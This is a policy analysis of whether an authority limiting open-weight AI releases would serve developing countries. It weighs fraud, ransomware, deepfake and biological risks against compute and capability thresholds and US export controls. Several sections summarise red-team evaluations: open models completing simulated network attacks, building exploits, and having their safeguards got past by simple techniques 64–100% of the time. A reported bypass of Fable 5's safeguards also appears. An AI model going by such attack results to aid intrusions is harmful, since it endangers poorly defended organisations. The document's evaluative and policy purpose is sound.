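The countries with the weakest defences aren't necessarily attacked the most, however. South Africa, in the continent's most digitally advanced region, accounted for 92% of the African ransomware that the security company TrendAI detected in 2025. This may partly reflect where TrendAI's customers are, and INTERPOL suspects that Central Africa's low numbers are due to underreporting. But criminals also go where there is money and where more systems are online. The poorest countries may be less exposed today than supporters of protection assume, although an attack could hurt them more.

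### Fraud and scam centres

In 2025, scams cost people in Australia, New Zealand and the countries of East and Southeast Asia an estimated $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. The Associated Press reported this estimate, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), in *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026). McPherson, writing for Reuters, noted that the losses exceed the GDP of several countries in the region.

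The total includes rich countries, so it doesn't show how much poor ones lost. Americans reported another $10 billion in losses to Southeast Asian scam operations in 2024, according to UN News (2026). The countries that host scam centres suffer in other ways, since the gangs exploit corrupt officials and hold some of the centres' workers captive.

INTERPOL estimates that cybercrime of all kinds did at least $5 billion of direct damage in Africa in 2025. Reported losses were $484 million, up from $192 million a year earlier, so the larger figure depends heavily on estimates of unreported crime. Of the countries that replied to the survey, 72% said they had scam centres.

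How much of this involves AI is unclear. INTERPOL states that 55% of African cybercrime cases involved AI, but that figure combines the 47% who answered "occasionally" with the 8% who answered "frequently", so it seems to be a count of survey answers rather than cases. In a separate global assessment, INTERPOL (2026) found AI-enhanced fraud 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, which gives criminals a strong reason to adopt AI. None of these figures separates open-weight models from closed ones.

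Much of the fraud needs no AI. In the African survey, 97% of countries reported mobile-money fraud. In Kenya, criminals used more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards to take over victims' phone numbers and drained about $3.8 million from their mobile wallets. INTERPOL mainly blames inconsistent identity checks, especially where phone companies cannot verify customers in real time.

Scammers who use AI mostly want fluent messages, convincing voices and fake identities, and models far below the frontier can supply these. In April 2025, UNODC estimated that scam centres made nearly $40 billion a year in profit, according to JURIST's *UN says Asia cybercrime syndicates expanding global reach with tech-fueled scams* (2025). The open-weight models that most worry governments today came out more than a year later. A model that is better at Javanese or Luganda also helps scammers, not only GoTo customers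 and Ugandan farmers. A limit strict enough to hinder this kind of fraud would probably block the models that developing countries most want to keep.

More capable models could make some difference. INTERPOL's global assessment warns that AI agents can plan and carry out a complete fraud campaign. Only the provider of a closed model could ban the accounts behind such a campaign.

### Ransomware and attacks on public systems

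Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In August 2025 an attack on Nigeria's customs service halted cargo clearance at the country's major ports and led to an estimated $18 million in storage fees. Suspected ransomware attacks also compromised monitoring systems for Uganda's power grid and corrupted data at the South African Weather Service, which disrupted services for aircraft and ships. Two-thirds of the agencies in INTERPOL's survey said victims could not recover their files.

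Attacks like these show why a country with few reserves would want protection, but they are weak evidence for controlling AI models. INTERPOL describes the more than 6,000 exploitable vulnerabilities found in African systems in 2025 as "well-documented, publicly known, and easily exploitable". It traces a breach of 500,000 records at Namibia's national telecoms provider to an administration page that was open to the internet. Attackers also widely use Sliver, a free hacking tool that is not an AI model. INTERPOL describes ransomware called PromptLock that uses generative AI to write its own code, but this is still an academic demonstration.

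### How well open-weight models can carry out cyberattacks

Recent tests give more reason to worry about the next few years. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The most capable open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.2, from Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote a risk framework for open-weight models.

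AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. CAISI (2026) reports that, on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that, once given initial access to the network, it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself.

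They added that the simulation had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms. It is therefore a poor guide to how Kimi K3 would do against a large bank, but a better guide to how it would do against a ministry without a security team.

Cost could matter as much as skill. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with a closed model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable Chinese open-weight model. At these prices, criminals could afford to attack a district hospital that would not have been worth a skilled hacker's time. Poor countries could then lose whatever protection they get from being less profitable targets.

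Z.AI announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. The company considered it so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks would be little help to an organisation that hasn't yet fixed publicly known flaws.

The security firm Irregular has since tested GLM-5.3 and found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. The earlier GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges in a multi-stage test, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.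 Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) went further in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, saying that GLM-5.3 can build complete, working attacks on software without human help. They compare it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier and given only a limited release because of this ability. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this conclusion, but Irregular and the Japanese institute also found large improvements.

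### Sexual and election deepfakes

Criminals can now make a realistic explicit image of someone from one ordinary photograph and use it for blackmail. In Ghana, losses among young victims rose fivefold in 2025, which INTERPOL attributes largely to deepfakes. Victims also suffer depression and isolation. Stigma keeps many from going to the police, and most agencies have no unit trained to help them.

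TrendAI recorded 600,000 cases of attempted sexual blackmail in Africa in 2025. This is the largest figure in this area, but it is less relevant to AI than it looks because most cases were mass emails from a network of hijacked computers, threatening to publish intimate material. Such a threat can frighten people even if the sender has no real or fake image of them.

Open weights probably contribute more to sexual deepfakes than to most fraud, because nobody can filter what a downloaded image generator produces. But image generators can be much smaller than frontier language models, and capable ones have been available for years. According to JURIST, UNODC reported a 600% increase in deepfake content linked to fraud in Southeast Asia in early 2024. An authority that controlled only frontier models would not have prevented that increase.

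The evidence on elections is thinner. INTERPOL describes fake videos of national leaders, but these advertised bogus trading platforms rather than candidates. Before Tanzania's 2025 election, attackers took over government-linked social media accounts and coordinated disinformation followed, but the attackers needed access to the accounts more than advanced AI.

### Biological risk

The argument for limiting biological capabilities relies on tests rather than recorded losses. AISI found in December 2025 that AI models outperformed PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tasks. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that the institute considers open-weight models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse". If someone used such a model to start an epidemic, a country with few laboratories and less money might detect it late and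 struggle to respond. The country could suffer badly even if the outbreak began on another continent.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that the model has weaker safeguards, but not that its answers would help someone build a weapon. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the biology tasks set by the safety group SaferAI, and was only a few months behind leading closed models.

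Closed models are part of this risk too, since AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The safeguards varied widely in strength, usually with the effort the company had put into them.

Anyone planning an attack would also need materials and a laboratory. The opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recommends stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would work against attackers using open or closed models, including models already public. It would complement release limits, and a developing country could support it without giving up any open-weight models.

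Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. Their warning is reasonable for biological risk, because a single successful attack could kill many people and governments could not withdraw the model afterwards. But the probability of such an attack is unknown, and a finance minister in a poor country has to weigh it against diseases that are already killing people.

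### Copies in circulation and defenders who use them

An authority created in 2027 could do nothing about GLM-5.3, which is already public. It could protect countries only from abilities that no published model yet has. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of models on Hugging Face that had been altered to remove their safeguards, so criminals would still have models to use.

These models also make each new release easier to justify. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained them to perform malicious tasks and concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts as new models are released. Several releases could each add very little risk but together add a lot. An authority would need a fixed limit to avoid this, but by the time it set one, published models might already have passed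 it.

Defenders also use open-weight models. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes how these models can review code and sort vulnerability reports in organisations whose data cannot leave their own systems. Z.AI says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

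Closed models can also find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A Kenyan hospital benefits when someone repairs a widely used program, even if Kenya had no part in the search. But foreign defenders have little reason to examine software that a local contractor wrote for a Kenyan county, and a downloadable model would let Kenyans examine it themselves.

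Defenders gain as much as attackers only if they can fix the flaws they find, and many African organisations have yet to fix flaws that were public years ago. Only a third of the agencies in INTERPOL's survey use AI to detect threats. A small government team also has to look after every machine, because an attacker needs to find only one that has been neglected. New open-weight models could therefore help attackers more than defenders in the countries with the fewest skilled staff, at least at first.

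### Which harms a release authority could reduce

A release authority would be most useful against cyberattacks by models stronger than any already published, and against models that could give real help with biological weapons. These are also the dangers a poor country can do least about by itself. Meta's decision not to publish Muse Spark, after finding high-risk biological and chemical abilities, suggests that an authority would have cases to decide.

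An authority for open weights could do little about most of the harm that developing countries suffer today. Scam centres, hijacked phone numbers, mass blackmail emails and ransomware that exploits old flaws would continue. So would sexual deepfakes, unless the authority also controlled small image generators. Identity checks by phone companies, software updates and trained investigators would probably do more against these problems than a limit on frontier models. The authority also would not address misuse of closed models.

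Even against stronger cyberattacks, the authority would mostly provide a delay. If open-weight models are about half a year behind closed ones, refusing a release could extend that gap until another developer published a similar model outside the authority's control. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but a country that couldn't pay anyone to update its hospitals' computers would be almost as exposed at the end of it as at the start.

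## Whether frontier thresholds would reach the models developing countries use

Supporters of a release authority can tell developing countries that it would judge only a few enormous models, while projects like GoTo's in Indonesia build on small ones. A threshold based on training compute would today exempt nearly every base model that developing countries have said they use. But several of the strongest open-weight models also fall below the compute limits now in law, so a compute threshold might do little to protect poor countries. A capability threshold would track the danger more closely, but it would soon cover small models too unless someone kept raising it, because they now catch up with leading closed models in about a year.

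### Compute, capability and rank

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Developers of models above it face the Act's most stringent requirements, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. California's law on frontier models sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither law stops a company from publishing weights, but a release authority could use either threshold. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins, and nobody has to design a test that the model might recognise as a test.

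A capability threshold would depend on what a model can do, such as how far it gets through a simulated attack on a company's network. This is closer to what governments fear, but the developer learns whether a model crosses the threshold only after paying to train it.

An authority could also rank models and examine only those near the top. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 580 models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 57.1 points to the leader's 59.9. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that the next-highest open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had 51.1. A rule covering every model within five points of the leader would have applied to only one open-weight model, Kimi K3.

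Some kind of threshold is better than one rule for all open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten most downloaded open text models, some were about 400 times larger than others. They add that size is an imperfect guide to risk.

### How much compute the models took

A rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to calculate the prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of 6.

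Training compute depends on a model's active parameters, the ones it uses to process each token. In most of the largest models, these are only a small part of the network. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

GoTo's newest model is built on Google's Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 14 trillion tokens. Training Gemma 3 therefore took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion), less than a quarter of the EU threshold.

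The table shows the same calculation for other models. Epoch AI supplies the totals for Llama and Qwen. The parameter and token counts for the rest come from *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Japanese national model, and from two Chinese developers' reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
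|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
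| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | No, by 3% | No |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Not published | About 2 × 10²⁵ if it used as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Probably | Almost certainly not |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The base models that developing countries have used rank low on this list. AI Singapore built one edition of SEA-LION version 3 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, the United Arab Emirates built its reasoning model K2-Think on Qwen 2.5. Even the largest open Qwen 2.5 model is under the EU limit.

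Further training by local developers adds little to a model's total training compute. GoTo trained Gemma 3 on 65 billion more tokens, which took about 10²² FLOP, or half a percent of the compute Google had already used to train the model.

Rich countries' national models are under the EU limit too. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the South Korean government's sovereign AI project with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Its developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, training would use roughly 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on numerical precision.

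It is harder to tell whether the largest releases of 2026 exceed the limits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ covers only the first stage of training, so a rule that counted later stages could easily push the model over the EU limit. Kimi K3 would cross that limit if it was trained on 16 trillion tokens. Its predecessor used 15.5 trillion, and developers have been using more data over time, so K3 probably did cross it. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach California's limit, almost five times what DeepSeek used. Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* reported that MiniMax, another Chinese company, was developing a model of similar size, with 2.7 trillion parameters.

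An authority could also misjudge how much compute a model was trained with. When developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen 2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Llama 3 70B at 2.0 × 10²⁵, though both are under 10²⁵. An official using such estimates to apply a 10²⁵ threshold might have delayed both models, which belong to families that national projects build on.

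Epoch AI's list of 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP includes one from a G77 member, the Saudi oil company Aramco's Metabrain, at an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵. A release authority would be involved only if Aramco wanted to publish the weights.

### Why a compute limit would miss capable models

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over a quarter as much. On Epoch AI's general capability index, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and the original GPT-4 scores 126. GPT-5 scores 150 and took perhaps eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, though Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. The EU limit would apply to GPT-4 and to Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, but not to the much stronger Kimi K2.5.

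Chinese developers have had to get more out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at more than ten times that of MiniMax and Z.AI combined. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3's design and training methods need about 40% of the compute that Kimi K2's did to predict text equally accurately. So a company could stay under a fixed compute limit and still publish a stronger model each year.

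A fixed limit also covers more models as companies spend more. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models, open and closed, above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Ordinary base models could eventually cross a fixed limit too. A 27-billion-parameter model would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if it were trained on about 62 trillion tokens, 4.4 times as many as Gemma 3 used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a model the size of GoTo's would cross the EU threshold in under a year and a half, although developers may run short of useful text first.

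### Small models that learn from large ones

The formula counts the compute a company uses to build the model it publishes, but not the compute used to build any stronger model that taught it. Developers now use distillation to train student models of every size. Moonshot AI trained nine specialist versions of Kimi K3 and distilled them into the one it released. DeepSeek built V4 in much the same way. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), with 0.9 billion parameters, was also distilled from several teachers.

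Distillation could reduce the effect of a refusal on developing countries. If an authority refused to let a company publish a large model, the company could use that model to train a "student" small enough to escape review, and publish the student instead. A ministry that could never have run the large model might lose almost nothing. But the student might have learned some of the abilities that led to the refusal, and an authority that noticed would want to cover students too. A 27-billion-parameter model could then need approval because of the model it was distilled from, however little compute its own training took.

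Such a rule would be very hard to apply, since outsiders often can't tell whether one model was trained on another's outputs. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI of using 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to train Kimi models. If the accusation is true, Kimi models were trained partly on the outputs of a closed model. An authority that counted such teacher models would have to settle disputes like this before a university in Jakarta could safely build on Kimi.

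Teacher models, which are used to help train other models, may be less likely to cross a compute limit than their size suggests. The Qwen model that helped train AI Singapore's SEA-LION in May 2026 has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion at a time. It would have to be trained on about 98 trillion tokens to cross the EU limit, three times as many as DeepSeek used. A limit on total parameters would be far worse for AI Singapore than one on compute.

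### How far open and small models trail

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models depend on the test:

| Test | How far open-weight models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index, first months of 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capability index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 to 6 months | *DeepSeek-V4* |

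*How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests and finds that open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose questions developers can't see. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap.

Models that fit on one machine are a little further behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. In February 2026, the hosted version of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 144.9 on Epoch's capability index. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's largest model of May 2025, scored 143.4. The margins of error overlap, so the Qwen model roughly matched Claude Opus 4 nine months later. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the Qwen model's weights take up about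 18 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

If an authority had set a fixed capability limit in May 2025 at the level of Claude Opus 4, a Qwen model that a district office could run on a machine under a desk would have exceeded it by the following February. This is the most serious problem with the claim that small models would escape frontier thresholds. The EU's compute limit would not cover the same model, which has only about 3 billion active parameters and would need to be trained on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach that limit.

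A general index may exaggerate how soon a limit would reach small models, which reason well but store fewer facts than large ones. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning when allowed to run for longer, but does worse on tests of knowledge because it has fewer parameters. If help with a biological weapon depends mostly on obscure facts, small models may stay under a biology limit for longer than under a general one, though the difference would shrink if they could look the facts up.

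### Whether public services will need the largest models

Only some national projects are moving to larger base models. AI Singapore went from a base model with 8 billion parameters to one with 120 billion in about two years. GoTo went from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion and got better results in its own tests.

Some tasks need a larger model more than others. Moonshot AI published scores for Kimi K3, which probably crosses the EU limit, and GLM-5.2, which came out a little earlier. Kimi K3 scores only slightly higher on difficult science questions (93.5 to 91.2), but much higher on legal research (44.2 to 31.3) and on AutomationBench, which tests AI agents (30.8 to 12.9). Moonshot chose these tests, but DeepSeek found a similar pattern in its own models, where the smaller V4-Flash matched V4-Pro on several agent tests and fell behind on the hardest.

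A chatbot that tells Ugandan farmers when to plant would probably lose little if an authority blocked the next Kimi model. An agent that checks a permit application against three databases, writes to the applicant and files the result might succeed much less often without the new model. Few governments run agents like this on open-weight models today, so the block would mostly affect services that don't exist yet.

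Countries would also need the hardware to run the model. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, whereas SEA-LION's May 2026 version needs 51 gigabytes of graphics memory. Neurohive concludes that Kimi K3 matters mainly for research, for distillation into smaller models and for organisations that already own many chips. Countries with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates and India, would therefore be the first to lose from a refusal. Nepal would lose only indirectly, because a regional cloud company could no longer host the model or because nobody had distilled a smaller one from it.

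### Designs that would spare ordinary use

The authority could set a moving compute limit, at a fixed share of the largest known training run, so that it rises as the frontier does. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. A limit at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the training compute of every open-weight model in the table. People who build on open weights would lose nothing, but the authority would have almost nothing to review, so the people it was supposed to protect would lose out.

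Under a time-lag rule, an authority could allow an open-weight model to be published a set time after closed models reached the same ability. The wait would depend as much on the test used to compare models as on the length of the lag. With a six-month lag, a leading open-weight model would wait about two months by Epoch AI's general index, and not at all by its cyber index or by the private tests. With a twelve-month lag, it would wait about eight months by the general index, five or six by the cyber index, and two to four by the private tests.

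This rule has some appeal for poor countries because it replaces a possible refusal with a wait of known length, and small models would rarely have to wait at all. Software companies that compete with users of closed models would lose the most. But the rule doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. If closed models gained the ability to design a pathogen a year ago, an open-weight model with the same ability would be allowed. A rank threshold has the same defect, and it would also require a review of the leading model in a year when no model was dangerous.

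Instead of measuring general ability, an authority could test only whether a model helps with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. A threshold based on general rank would have stopped Kimi K3, which ranked fourth in the world in general ability, but a cyber limit set at the level of the best closed models would have let it through. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on a browser component. The previous best open-weight model had scored 24%, and the leading closed models were well ahead. In British and American government tests, Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, according to Neurohive.

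The same design could block models that a general ranking might allow. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. An organisation that installs updates late would be exposed for longer.

Speech and translation models would pass such tests easily, so this design is the best one for most of the projects in Africa and Southeast Asia. Programmers and security teams are the most likely to lose, because a model that is good at finding and repairing flaws is usually good at exploiting them. A cyber limit would restrict the models available to a Kenyan team checking its county's software. Small developers could also lose if every release needed an expensive test.

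A low compute threshold could address the cost of testing by exempting smaller models. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, LLM-jp-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama would be exempt, while Gemma 3 27B would need a test. But the Qwen model that matched Claude Opus 4 would almost certainly be exempt too. An authority that wanted to identify small, capable models would need a cheap first test for all small models, and developers in poor countries would need someone else to pay for it.

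Without an exemption for adaptations, a local model might count as being as large as its base, and every university that fine-tuned an approved model would have to apply again. Epoch AI reports that discussions about the EU's rules pointed towards exempting fine-tuned versions unless they "significantly modify" the risk. Extra compute would be a poor test of whether the risk has changed, since removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than teaching it Javanese. A better exemption would cover language and subject training but not changes that remove safeguards or add skills in a dangerous field.

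Local teams would lose nothing under such an exemption, but it would help them only after the authority had approved the base model. GoTo, for example, could not adapt a Google model if the authority had not allowed Google to publish it.

For most developing countries, the least burdensome combination is probably tests for particular dangers, a simple first check for small models and an exemption for ordinary adaptations. This combination is also the most demanding for testers. Checking a compute limit takes only arithmetic and honest reporting by the developer, but testing for biological dangers requires specialists, whom few countries have.

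### What evidence would settle the question

Companies already have some of the missing numbers. If Moonshot AI published the number of tokens it used to train Kimi K3, anyone could work out whether the model crosses the EU limit. National projects could help by naming the base models they use, including the exact versions. In January 2026, ten of the 50 model projects in the CNAS index had not disclosed whether they used a base model.

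Testing models just above and just below a proposed threshold on real public-service tasks, in Swahili or Khmer rather than English, would be harder but more useful. If the smaller models did the work nearly as well, developing countries would have little reason to oppose the limit. If agents built on the smaller models succeeded less than half as often as those built on the larger ones, as the AutomationBench scores might suggest, the availability of small models would be much less reassuring.

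Testers would also need to remove the safeguards from models of about 30 billion parameters, train them further on dangerous material and measure what they could then do. They could also distil a model with known dangerous abilities into a small one and check how many of those abilities it learns. If small models stayed weak in biology and cyberattacks after this, an authority could exempt them from review permanently. If they didn't, it would have to choose between reviewing the models that developing countries depend on and accepting that it couldn't control the danger.

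## How US and Chinese national controls already limit foreign access

The US and Chinese governments can each block foreign access to models made by their own companies without asking anyone else. The United States did so for 18 days in June 2026, and China published draft rules in October that would make such cutoffs easier. A developing country deciding whether to support a release authority should therefore compare it with control by these two governments, rather than with a world in which every model is free to download.

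### The US diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI diffusion rule. Much of it was about advanced chips, and Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes a worldwide licence requirement for exporting them, with exceptions for some destinations.

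In effect, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and its close allies, about twenty countries in all, faced few limits on chips, as *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls* summarises. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Most other countries were in the middle tier, with capped chip imports. No G77 member was in the top tier, not even rich ones such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

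BIS also added a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that this exemption weakened the rule, because the rule didn't cover most open development. The exemption was probably the best part of the rule for developing countries. A ministry in Nairobi could have kept downloading Llama, though the chip limits might have made it harder to find a data centre able to run the largest version.

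Biden's AI diffusion rule would have made closed models harder to obtain. *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion*, an article in From the New World, objected that under the rule American companies could barely run or adapt their best models in middle-tier countries. The article predicted that these countries would turn to China for their AI infrastructure.

The diffusion rule's licence requirement covered only unpublished model weights. It did not restrict open release, and a company could avoid the requirement by publishing its weights.

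Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but BIS withdrew the rule two days earlier. It told its officials not to enforce the requirements and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) noted that none had appeared by August 2026. Within four months, the United States had put most of the developing world in a second tier and then abandoned the tiers. Foreign governments could comment like anyone else but had no vote on either decision.

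### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

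Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that someone had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and said that the flaws the model found as a result were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But it also said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

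The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a company that a specific export needs a licence. Harvard Law Review described it as a secret letter, issued without warning, that effectively withdrew a technology worldwide. It is unclear whether BIS had the power to do this, since Lawfare doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export under the regulations.

The US Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. The commerce secretary wrote that a licence is "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations,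 according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. Foreign customers had to wait while Anthropic and the US government settled the matter between themselves.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the order did lasting damage to trust in American suppliers. The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model without borders that any company could download. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat both releases as responses to the order.

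The order may have affected the timing and the advertising, but a model like GLM-5.2 could not have been trained so quickly. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention Singapore's move to Qwen, which came months before the order. Their stronger evidence is from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026. This growth also began well before June, so fear of being cut off can explain only part of it, and low prices probably explain more.

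### The G7's "trusted partners"

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the American order was in force, and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give some foreigners access to advanced American models. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the partners "could be countries or companies" and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

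Under such a scheme, a Kenyan bank might qualify even if Kenya did not, perhaps because American banks depend on its systems. A county hospital would have a much weaker claim, though it may need the help more. iTnews reports no criteria for choosing partners and no role for countries outside the G7 in setting them. The scheme also concerned access to closed models for defence, so it would not give a university weights to adapt to Swahili.

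### How US controls could reach published weights

Neither the diffusion rule nor the June order applied to published weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* attributes this to how hard such weights are to contain. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

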